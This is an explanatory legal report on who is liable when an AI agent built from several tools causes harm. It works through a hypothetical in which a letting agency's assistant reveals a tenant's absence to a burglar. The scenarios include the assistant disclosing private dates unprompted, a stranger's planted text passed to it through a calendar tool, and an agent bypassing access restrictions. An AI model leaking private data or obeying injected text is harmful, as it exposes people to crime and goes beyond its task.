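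A connector can also be defective in itself. If the calendar reader returns a year of private notes when the agent asks for next Tuesday, the provider has supplied a defective part. The case is less clear if the reader returns only what the agent asked for, but was designed for people who look up one day at a time. Its maker could compare itself to the company that sold the slower disc in *Huynh*. The agent developer introduced the faster lookups and was better placed to notice the mismatch.

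### What could a tool provider warn about?

The message sender's provider could warn that messages may reach people outside the business, but everyone knows this. It would be more useful for the calendar reader's provider to warn that free-text notes may reveal when a home is empty. That provider would normally warn the agent developer, since it has no contact with the tenants.

In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's supreme court considered when a supplier can rely on its buyer to pass on a warning. Special Electric had supplied a particularly dangerous kind of asbestos to Johns-Manville, which used it in cement pipe. William Webb handled the pipe and became ill. The court held that a supplier can satisfy its duty to warn by warning the immediate buyer, or by selling to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. In either case, the supplier must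 also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people who will encounter the product.

Special Electric could not show that it met these conditions. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but that general expertise was not enough. There was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous this kind was, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that it was safer than other kinds.

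The developer of an AI agent probably knows that AI agents disclose too much, but it may not know what property letting agents write in their calendars. A careful provider would tell the developer. The provider could also label each note as private in the data that the tool returns, so that the developer's software can keep the note out of messages to outsiders. Courts have mostly dealt with warnings that people read, and whether a label read by software counts as a warning is an open question. Such a label may work better than a paragraph in a manual, but a provider could hardly rely on it if the provider knew that the developer's system ignored such labels.

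### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, settles that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier than in the original text. An assistant already on sale before then stays under the old law, although a later update that substantially modifies it could bring it under the new one.

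A company is an agent's manufacturer if it develops the agent or sells it under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises. Information such as an address is not a product, but the software that looks it up can be.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose a better design. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, any ability it has to acquire new features, and how other products used with it could foreseeably affect it. The preamble, which guides judges in reading the directive, adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. An agent developer would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that nobody had chosen the combination.

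**Control over added tools.** The agent's manufacturer is also liable for a defective component if it controlled the component's connection to the agent. It has control if it adds the component itself, or authorises or consents to someone else adding it. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so the address lookup would probably qualify.

Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands, or not forbidding others. A platform that merely supports an open protocol is therefore not liable for every tool that works with it. A platform probably has consented if it approves each tool before listing it or advertises a tool as part of its agent. In the directive's example, a television is promised with a video app that the buyer has to download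 from another company's site. If the app is defective, the manufacturers of the television and the app are both liable.

**Makers of components.** A tool provider is liable if its tool was defective, was connected to the agent within the control of the agent's manufacturer, and made the agent defective. It is not liable if it proves that the fault lies in the agent's design or in the manufacturer's instructions to the provider. This resembles the first part of section 5. The second part has no direct European equivalent, so a provider that helped design a bad combination but supplied a sound tool may be safer in Europe than in the United States.

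**Changes by customers.** A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a substantial modification must create or increase a hazard and alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. If the letting agency connects the assistant to the homes' electronic door locks, that may well be a substantial modification, but adding a second calendar almost certainly is not. The more kinds of tools a developer considers in its risk assessment, the less easily it can argue that a customer's addition was a substantial modification.

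The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a connector is therefore exempt. But a company that builds the connector into an agent it sells can be liable for the connector's defects. A provider is also not exempt if it supplies the software in exchange for money, or for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

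**Proof.** The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once he shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form he can understand. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction", but that term may not cover an assistant that sent a polite and accurate email.

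Another presumption would help the tenant more. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, he only has to show that the defect or effect is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but tests published in 2025 had already shown that agents disclose more than they should.

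### Which countries have passed the new law?

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria had consulted on a draft, but five days before the deadline its government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

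A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a tenant in a country that is late in passing the new law could not sue the agent developer under the directive. Courts there would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the tenant might have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

National laws may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows this, but Reed Smith found some differences. Finland will not let manufacturers rely on the state of scientific knowledge as a defence, and the directive permits that exclusion. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also seem to make it easier to obtain the presumption for complex cases, and it is less clear that the directive permits this.

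The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have helped victims with claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and one Green member wanted them to cover the testing and development of AI, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. However, the Act mainly sets duties for companies and does not give victims a general right to compensation.

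### Version B in the United States and Europe

Assume that the agency uses the assistant as the developer supplied it, with the three tools included.

| Company | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Liable if the court accepts that the assistant is a product and that a reasonable design would have kept the dates out of the message | Liable if the assistant lacked the safety that the public could expect |
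| Model developer | Liable only if the model was defective or the company substantially helped to design the assistant | Liable only if the model was defective, and not if the fault lay in the assistant's design |
| Tool providers | Probably not liable for sound tools, unless they helped to design the combination | Probably not liable for sound tools |
| Letting agency | Not a seller, so the tenant needs another kind of claim | Liable only if it presented itself as the manufacturer or had substantially modified the assistant |

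The European rules make it easier to establish the agent developer's liability. Under the directive, a third party's act, such as the burglar's crime, does not reduce the liability of a company whose defective product also caused the damage, while American courts may still ask whether the crime broke the chain of causation.

But the tenant could still lose in Europe because the directive may not cover stolen property. It covers death and injury, "damage to, or destruction of, any property", and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. A burglar who carries off a television has neither damaged nor destroyed it in the ordinary sense. The tenant could probably recover the cost of a broken door, but it is uncertain whether he could recover the $100,000. He could argue that property he will never get back is effectively destroyed, and that the directive aims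 at a high level of protection. The company would answer that the list is exhaustive. National courts could disagree until the EU's Court of Justice decides. If the burglar also took equipment that the tenant used only for work, the directive would not cover it whichever argument succeeded.

American law is more favourable to the tenant on this point. The Third Restatement refers to "harm" to the claimant's property, a term that can more easily include theft. The tenant can also add a negligence claim.

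Product liability rules rarely help a victim who loses only money, because the directive excludes purely economic loss and American courts usually refuse to compensate it. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent.

The disclosure of the tenant's absence is not enough for a claim under the directive either, because the directive excludes privacy infringements on their own, but it still allows claims under other laws. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by unlawful use of their personal data. A business that decides how to use the data avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The European tenant's best claim for the stolen property may therefore be a data protection claim against the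 letting agency.

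## Which immunities and contracts protect platforms and tool providers?

A statute may protect a company that would otherwise be liable to the tenant. In the United States, technology companies most often rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which shields websites from claims over what their users post. Contracts cannot stop the tenant from suing, but they can determine which company ends up paying.

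### Section 230

Section 230(c)(1) protects a defendant if three conditions hold:

1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a term that covers most online services.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Someone else provided that information.

If a user defames somebody on Facebook, the user is responsible and Meta is not, according to the magazine Reason. This is usually true even if Meta knows about the post. But a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of that information. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

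In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website becomes a co-author, and loses protection, if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. To join, they had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the site used the answers to filter search results. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* emphasises that users had to choose from drop-down menus. The court found that the site had lost protection for its questions and filters, but not for a comments box in which users wrote whatever they liked. The site still won in 2012, when the court decided that the housing discrimination laws did not cover choosing a roommate.

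### Claims about design

Some claims avoid Section 230 because they do not treat the company as a publisher. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a car crash that killed three young men after one of them had used a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The parents of two of them alleged that many users expected a reward for exceeding 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit let their negligent design claim proceed because Snap could have changed the filter without monitoring or editing anyone's posts.

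*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a 10-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge". The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts this with two 2019 decisions, *Force v. Facebook* and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, in which other appeals courts protected recommendations. The result may therefore depend on where the victim sues.

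State courts have also allowed design claims. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state pursue claims against Meta over Instagram features that allegedly harm children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. A month earlier, a California jury had found Meta and YouTube liable in a similar case.

Even a good Section 230 defence is now less valuable. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects the defence. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) predicts longer and more expensive lawsuits. *Section 230 stories* (Masnick and Beadon) argues that the section's main benefit had been to end weak cases as early as possible.

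### Why an agent fits the immunity poorly

Section 230 protects companies that carry other people's words, while an AI model usually produces new ones. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the section, thinks it does not protect a chatbot's own output, according to Reason. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it significant that Character.AI had not raised the defence in a suit over its chatbots. But the courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers such output.

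The closest rulings came on 24 March 2026, when Richard Seeborg, a federal district judge in San Francisco, decided two cases about fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares them. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 because Meta had created that language, even if the scammers had inspired it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had written the advertisements.

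According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, no court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let a claim proceed on the theory used in *Bouck*. But in June Seeborg dismissed the investors' case under a federal statute that bars many securities suits based on state law. The statute applied because the investors had argued that Meta helped to make the false statements.

*Bouck* also bears on whether a company knows what its software has processed. Meta said that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements, and Seeborg called this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman objects that Seeborg barely considered when a machine can "know" something. If other courts followed Seeborg, the tenant could more easily rely on a warning that an agent developer's monitoring software had processed but no employee had read.

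In version B of the letting-agency case, the assistant put the address and the dates together and wrote the message, which looks like a material contribution to the harm. The agent developer could argue that other people had supplied the address and the dates. It could also point to Section 230's definition, which covers software that picks, chooses and analyses content, but that definition only helps it to qualify as an interactive computer service.

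The tenant would also argue, as in *Lemmon*, that the missing check on outgoing messages is a design defect. The developer's best reply is that Snap could change its filter without looking at anyone's messages, while this check would have to examine the content of each message, as an editor does. That reply is weaker when the developer's own product wrote the message. If an agent deletes files or breaks into a computer, the claim is not about publishing.

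Using AI does not by itself end the immunity. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in California held that a website could use AI to moderate posts and keep its immunity.

### Tools that pass on other people's data

The message sender has the strongest case for Section 230 immunity because it delivers text it did not write. The calendar reader also has a strong case if it returns notes exactly as staff entered them. In version C, a claim that the calendar reader should have blocked the stranger's text would treat its provider as a publisher, while a claim that it should have marked the text as coming from outside is closer to a design claim.

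The address lookup is harder to classify because its provider may be protected if it displays records supplied by others unchanged, but not if it turns them into new content. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), the Fourth Circuit refused to protect a background-check company that had allegedly summarised criminal records in a misleading way. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a similar ruling against LiveRamp, which allegedly compiled files on people for sale. The judge treated LiveRamp as a provider of the files because it was at least partly responsible for creating them.

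The nearest case for a platform that lets others add tools is *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk ran a kind of app store for software that reprograms vehicles, and the government alleged that drivers used it to disable emissions controls. The federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 did not bar the case, because EZ Lynk had allegedly worked with the software's creators. An agent platform that only lists tools is therefore safer than one that helps develop them.

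### The copyright safe harbour

Since Section 230 does not cover copyright, Congress created a separate safe harbour in 1998, in section 512 of the Copyright Act. It protects online services from damages when they carry, temporarily store, host or link to infringing material. To qualify, a service must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and accommodate standard technical measures for protecting works. A host must also:

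- register an agent to receive copyright notices;
- remove material promptly after a valid notice, or once it learns of the infringement in another way;
- receive no direct financial benefit from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

Cox could not use the safe harbour in its dispute with the record companies, because an earlier decision had ruled it out for the period in question. The companies argued that the safe harbour would have no purpose if internet providers were not liable for serving known infringers. In the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion, Justice Thomas answered that section 512, which contains the safe harbour, creates defences, not liability. Section 512 also provides that a company's failure to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against its argument that its conduct was lawful.

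Justice Sotomayor objected to the ruling partly because it would leave the safe harbour with no effect, as Cox's own lawyer had conceded. She added that a provider liable for promoting infringement or designing its service for infringement could hardly claim to have reasonably implemented a policy against it.

She is largely right about internet providers facing contributory claims. But section 512 also covers direct and vicarious infringement, and *Cox* did not change the law on either, so a company that hosts users' files still has a good reason to comply with it.

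The safe harbour would give little protection to the agent developer whose assistant copied a guidebook chapter for 300 tenants. A service that carries material qualifies only if someone else starts the transmission and the service does not select the material. The message-sending service can meet both conditions, but the assistant selected the chapter. The protection for hosts covers storage at a user's direction, but the publisher is complaining about the copying.

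### Guns and European hosts

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) barred Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson over criminal misuse of guns. The act makes an exception for knowing violations of laws on selling or marketing guns. Under that exception, Connecticut's supreme court in 2019 let families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue Remington under the state's unfair trade practices law over how it had marketed a rifle. Remington's insurers later settled for $73 million.

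A similar statute for AI would probably protect the developer in version A, where a staff member deliberately misused the assistant, unless the developer had knowingly broken a relevant law. It might not apply to version B, because the burglar who committed the crime never used the assistant, and the employee who did use it had only asked for repair quotes.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022), a host is not liable for illegal material that a user asked it to store if it did not know about the material or removed it promptly after finding out. For damages claims, knowing facts that made the illegality apparent counts as knowing about the material. The host must also remain neutral. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could lose the older version of this exemption by helping sellers promote their offers.

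An agent that writes and sends a message does more than store a user's material. The hosting exemption also would not defeat the European tenant's data protection claim against the letting agency. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace could not use the older hosting exemption to avoid its own GDPR duties.

### Proposed protection for AI developers

U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI to serve a client. In return, the developer must publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behaviour, with limited redactions, and document its known failings. It has 30 days to update these after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new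 failing. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

The letting agency's assistant shows how narrow this immunity is. A licensed property manager might count as a professional, but an unlicensed assistant would not. The bill also defines an "error" as an output that is false, misleading or incomplete, or a failure to do something the product claims to do. The message in version B was accurate, so to claim the immunity, the developer might have to argue that its own product had failed.

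PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* listed the bill as still in committee. Unless Congress passes the bill first, it will lapse at the same time as the AI LEAD Act.

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House goes further, asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* points out that, unlike Section 230, this shield does not depend on who published something. Alston & Bird finds the shield's intended reach unclear. The framework would preserve generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence claims might survive. California's AB 316 looks more vulnerable because it applies only to AI.

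Congress does not appear to have passed any such law. Several proposals were under discussion in 2026:

- In June two House members released a draft that would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties proposed in July, would set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).
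- Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports. By late September the talks had stalled, and any committee vote would have to follow the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).
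- A House Democrat's draft would instead make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### How contracts move the loss

Companies can use contracts to decide how they share losses, without waiting for Congress. A supplier's terms of use typically disclaim some kinds of liability and cap the rest. A marketplace agreement may require each tool provider to indemnify the platform, which means covering the platform's losses from claims caused by the provider's tool.

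Suppose the letting agency pays $500 a month for its assistant. The contract limits the developer's liability to the last 12 months' fees and requires the agency to indemnify the developer for claims arising from the agency's use of the assistant. If the tenant wins $100,000 from the agency, the agency can recover at most $6,000 from the developer. If the tenant wins the same amount from the developer, the developer can demand all of it from the agency. The agency bears most of the loss in both cases, even if the main fault was in the assistant's design.

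Software suppliers' indemnities often exclude claims that arise from combining their product with someone else's, which is how an agent normally works. Many US states enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract makes this coverage clear. Frankfurt Kurnit expects suppliers to make human oversight a condition of the contract, so an agency whose staff approved messages without reading them might be in breach.

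An indemnity protects its holder only if the company that gave it can pay. If the agency is insolvent, the developer has to pay the tenant and cannot recover the money. A platform has the same problem when a tool provider is a single programmer, which is a reason to require insurance.

None of these terms reduces what the tenant can claim, because he did not agree to them. He did sign a lease, but California law voids any term in a home lease that waives the landlord's duty to take care to prevent damage to a tenant's property. The EU's new product liability directive likewise bars companies from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person.

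The tenant usually cannot enforce the companies' contracts either. In *Bouck*, the investors argued that Meta had broken its terms of service by allowing scam advertisements. Seeborg held that the terms imposed duties on users and did not require Meta to prevent fraud. A contract claim based on a platform's rule against disclosing private information would probably fail for the same reason, though the tenant could use the rule as evidence that the platform had foreseen the danger.

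## How can a victim prove the cause, and how is the loss divided?

Even a company with no immunity has to pay the tenant only if its carelessness or defective product caused his loss. Courts usually decide this with the but-for test, asking whether the loss would have happened without the carelessness. If it probably would have, the carelessness was not a cause.

The victim has to show that the harm would probably have been avoided if the company had taken care. It is not enough to show that the harm would have been avoided if the company's tool had not existed. In version B of the letting-agency case, the burglar would not have received the dates without the message sender, but the message sender's provider did nothing wrong. The agent developer left out a check on outgoing messages, so the tenant has to show that such a check would probably have kept the dates from the burglar.

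### When either of two parts would have been enough

Suppose the assistant has address-lookup tools from two different suppliers. The tenant had asked both suppliers not to give out his address, and both carelessly ignored him. The assistant calls both tools, and each returns his address. Each supplier can say that the burglar would have learned the address from the other. Under the but-for test, neither supplier caused the burglary, although the burglar had no other source for the address.

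Courts faced this problem long before software, in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Many held that a person who had carelessly started one of the fires was liable because that fire was a "substantial factor" in the loss. This reasoning gives the right result but doesn't explain what makes a factor substantial.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a more exact test, which the law professor Richard Wright later developed and named. A part is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. To apply the test, a court would:

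1. list the conditions that were actually present;
2. choose a group of them that was enough to produce the loss;
3. remove the part in question and ask whether the rest of the group would still have been enough.

To test whether the first lookup was a cause, the court can consider a group made up of the calendar reader, the first lookup, the message sender and the burglar, leaving out the second lookup. That group was enough for the burglary but would not have been without the first lookup, so the first lookup was a cause. The same reasoning makes the second lookup a cause too. If the assistant also checked the weather that morning, the weather service was not a cause, because any group that was enough for the burglary would still be enough without it.

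The test is less helpful when the complaint is about a missing precaution. Suppose the tenant complains that there was no screen for approving messages, but the agency's staff would have approved everything unread. In *McWilliams v. Sir William Arrol* (1962), a Scottish case, an employer that had failed to provide a safety belt was not liable for a steel worker's fatal fall, because he would probably not have worn the belt. The developer could make the same argument about the screen, but not about a fixed rule blocking the dates, which works whether or not anybody is paying attention.

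### When nobody knows who caused the harm

In the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948), three men were hunting quail. Two of them fired at a bird in the direction of the third, Charles Summers, who was 75 yards away, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but the pellet came from only one gun and nobody could tell which. Each man was equally likely to have fired it, and an even chance is not enough to prove a case against either.

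The court shifted the burden of proof to the two hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury. Otherwise both would have escaped liability, although one of them had certainly shot the victim. The court left the hunters to work out how to share the cost.

*Summers* would help the tenant if the log showed that only one of the two careless lookups had returned a result, but not which one. Usually, though, he will be unsure about something else, such as whether the calendar reader returned more notes than the assistant requested or the assistant requested more than it needed. In that case one company was careless and the other may have done nothing wrong, whereas both hunters in *Summers* were careless.

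An earlier California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), is closer to the tenant's position. A patient was injured while unconscious during an operation and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had done it. The court let him proceed against all of them and required them to explain what had happened. The tenant also could not see what happened inside the assistant. But the people in *Ybarra* had all cared for the same patient, and a court may hesitate to demand an explanation from five companies that never dealt with the tenant and may not know what the others' systems did.

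In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a much larger group of possible wrongdoers. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after many years she could not identify the maker of her mother's pills. *Summers* did not fit because only five companies were before the court, and quite possibly none of them had made the pills.

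The court decided that if Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would have to pay in proportion to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. A company with 20 percent of sales would pay 20 percent of her loss. If 100 victims had equal losses, that company's pills would have injured about 20 of them, and it would pay the equivalent of 20 full losses. Its total payments would therefore roughly match the harm it caused, but its payment to any one victim would not. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay a victim even though it had most likely played no part in her injury.

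Dividing liability by market share makes little sense for most agents. All DES pills carried the same risk, but a calendar reader and a message sender contribute to harm in different ways, and neither becomes more dangerous by having more customers. Even AI models that a developer could swap for one another may leak private details at different rates. The rule might work for suppliers that resell the same address database, if the assistant could have used any of them and nobody recorded which one it used.

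In an agent case, somebody could have recorded what caused the harm. The Supreme Court of California distinguished *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) from *Sindell* because Sindell's evidence was missing mainly due to the passage of time. In *Haft*, a man and his young son had drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. Nobody saw how they drowned, but a lifeguard would have. The court therefore made the motel prove that its breach had not caused the deaths.

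The tenant could argue that a developer that keeps no log has likewise deprived him of evidence. This argument is stronger than one based on *Summers* or *Sindell*, but the motel had broken a law. Failing to keep a log is not a breach unless a statute or ordinary care required the developer to keep one. US courts can penalise a company for destroying records that it had a duty to preserve, but usually not for failing to create records in the first place.

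### Which records would a court need?

In all three versions of the letting-agency case, the burglar ends up with the tenant's details. Without records of what happened before that, a court could not even tell which version had happened.

| Record | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether the staff member asked for the disclosure (version A) or only for repair quotes (version B), and whether the developer had told the model to keep absences private |
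| Tool calls | Whether the assistant asked the calendar for one day or for the whole year |
| Outputs | Whether a tool returned more than the assistant had requested, whether it passed on a stranger's planted text (version C), and what the final message contained |
| Identity and version of each component | Which model, agent and tools were running that day, and who supplied them |

Even a complete log records only what happened, while the but-for test depends on what would have happened otherwise. An expert could estimate this by rerunning the task. Because a model can respond differently each time, the expert might run the task 200 times as it was and 200 times with the missing check added. If the dates leaked in 180 of the first set and 10 of the second, the check would very probably have prevented the loss. But the expert would need the same version of the model, and its developer may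 have withdrawn it by the time of the trial.

### What current standards supply

The technology for keeping such a log already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for recording what software does, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has a field for nearly everything in the table. However, for a run of an agent, it always requires only the type of operation and the name of the model's provider. It requires the agent's name, identifier and version when they are available. The instructions, the list of tools and the messages, which contain the tool calls and their results, are all optional.

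An agent developer could therefore follow the standard and still have no record of what the staff member asked for or what the calendar returned. The recorded model provider may also be wrong, because the software fills in the name from the information it has, and another company may actually be running the model.

The content is optional for good reasons. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal information, and the letting agency's log would list empty homes. The format is also unfinished, since the conventions for agents and for the Model Context Protocol still had "Development" status in May 2026, according to the database company Greptime (2026).

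Identity standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that asks for views on a possible demonstration project. NIST thinks each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. That would help the tenant establish which company's agent acted and for whom.

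NIST also asked how to make records of agents' actions tamper-proof, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026). This matters in court because the company that keeps the log is often the one the victim is suing. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that the demonstration was still being planned in November. Even if NIST finished a guide, companies would not be obliged to follow it.

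### Proposals to make the cause easier to prove

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log whenever one agent hands work to another. The log would record which agent acted, who built that agent, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because a log is of little use if nobody can connect an agent to its developer.

The proposal covers the right information, but the letting agency's assistant only calls tools and never hands work to another agent, so the duty would help the tenant only if it extended to tool calls. A legal duty to keep logs would also strengthen the argument from *Haft*, because a developer without a log would then have broken the law, as the motel had. Lawmakers would need to limit who may read the logs and how long companies keep them, or the logs could cause the kind of harm they are meant to explain.

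Srinivasan suggests a presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent. In the letting-agency case, the tenant would then know to sue the agent developer, which designed the combination and would have to produce the evidence. European law already goes some way towards this with its rules on disclosure and presumed defects.

How much the presumption would help the tenant depends on what the court presumes. If it presumes only causation, the tenant still has to prove carelessness or a defect, and if it presumes a share of the blame, lawmakers have to say how large a share. The developer could probably rebut the presumption in version A by producing the staff member's request, and in version C by producing the planted text. In version B, the log would mostly show the assistant disclosing the dates unprompted, so the presumption would be hard to rebut, which seems right. Where the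 agency runs the agent on its own computers, it would be better to apply the presumption to the deployer, because the developer may have no log to produce.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to organise the evidence once a court has it. Their "Operational Agency Graph" is a diagram with a point for each person, company and AI agent involved. Arrows show who influenced whom. Each has a label, such as "control prompt", and a weight of heavy, moderate or light, which depends on the AI system's goals, predictions and safety design.

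In the hypothetical market-report case, the developer had put speed above legal compliance, the agent's own log contained a warning of infringement, and the only safeguard was a list of blocked sites that was easy to get around, so the developer's arrow is heavy. The user's arrow is light if they innocently asked for a report, but heavy if they told the agent to bypass access restrictions.

In version B, the arrow from the agent developer to the assistant would probably be heavy, because the developer did not build in a check on outgoing messages despite published evidence of leaks. The agency's arrow might be moderate, because it let the assistant read the dates, and the staff member's would be light. Ordinary tools have no category of their own, although their providers could appear as companies.

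A judge or jury could find such a diagram useful, especially with dozens of agents, but it doesn't determine anyone's share of the loss. Two experts could disagree about whether the same email makes an arrow moderate or heavy, and there is no rule for turning "heavy" into a percentage. The weights also combine carelessness with causation. A developer's arrow could be heavy because its safeguards were poor, even if better ones would not have prevented this particular burglary. Mukherjee and Chang do not offer the graph as a substitute for examining the facts. They accept that some unexpected behaviour may be impossible to trace to a design choice, that courts would need technical experts, and that legislatures would have to require better records.

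### Who pays when one wrongdoer has no money?

Once the tenant has proved that several companies are liable, a court has to divide the loss between them. Suppose that in version A, despite the difficulty of proving causation, a jury finds that the companies' carelessness also contributed to the burglary. It assigns 50 percent of the blame for the $100,000 loss to the staff member, 25 percent to the letting agency, 15 percent to the agent developer and 10 percent to the three tool providers together. The model developer was not at fault. The staff member is insolvent, and the calculation leaves out the burglar, who has no money either.

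Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The tenant collects $25,000, $15,000 and $10,000, a total of $50,000, and bears the other half of the loss himself. If the jury had also assigned the burglar a share, the tenant would recover less.

Under joint and several liability, he can collect the whole $100,000 from any one of them. The company that pays can then claim contributions from the others. If the law spreads the insolvent staff member's half among the rest in proportion to their own fault, the ratio of 25 to 15 to 10 produces these results:

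| Defendant | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability, after reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member (insolvent) | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Letting agency | 25% | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent developer | 15% | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Tool providers together | 10% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| **Tenant recovers** | | **$50,000** | **$100,000** |

If the tool providers turned out to be insolvent too, the agency would pay $62,500 and the developer $37,500.

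Supporters of the two rules disagree about who should bear the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay. Those who favor joint and several liability say that the careless companies that helped cause the loss should bear it, rather than a victim who did nothing wrong. Opponents answer that a tool provider with a small part of the blame may have to pay for everything, at least at first, just because it has money. Even after the others contribute, the tool providers here pay twice their share of the fault. The choice of rule also affects how much each company will spend on precautions.

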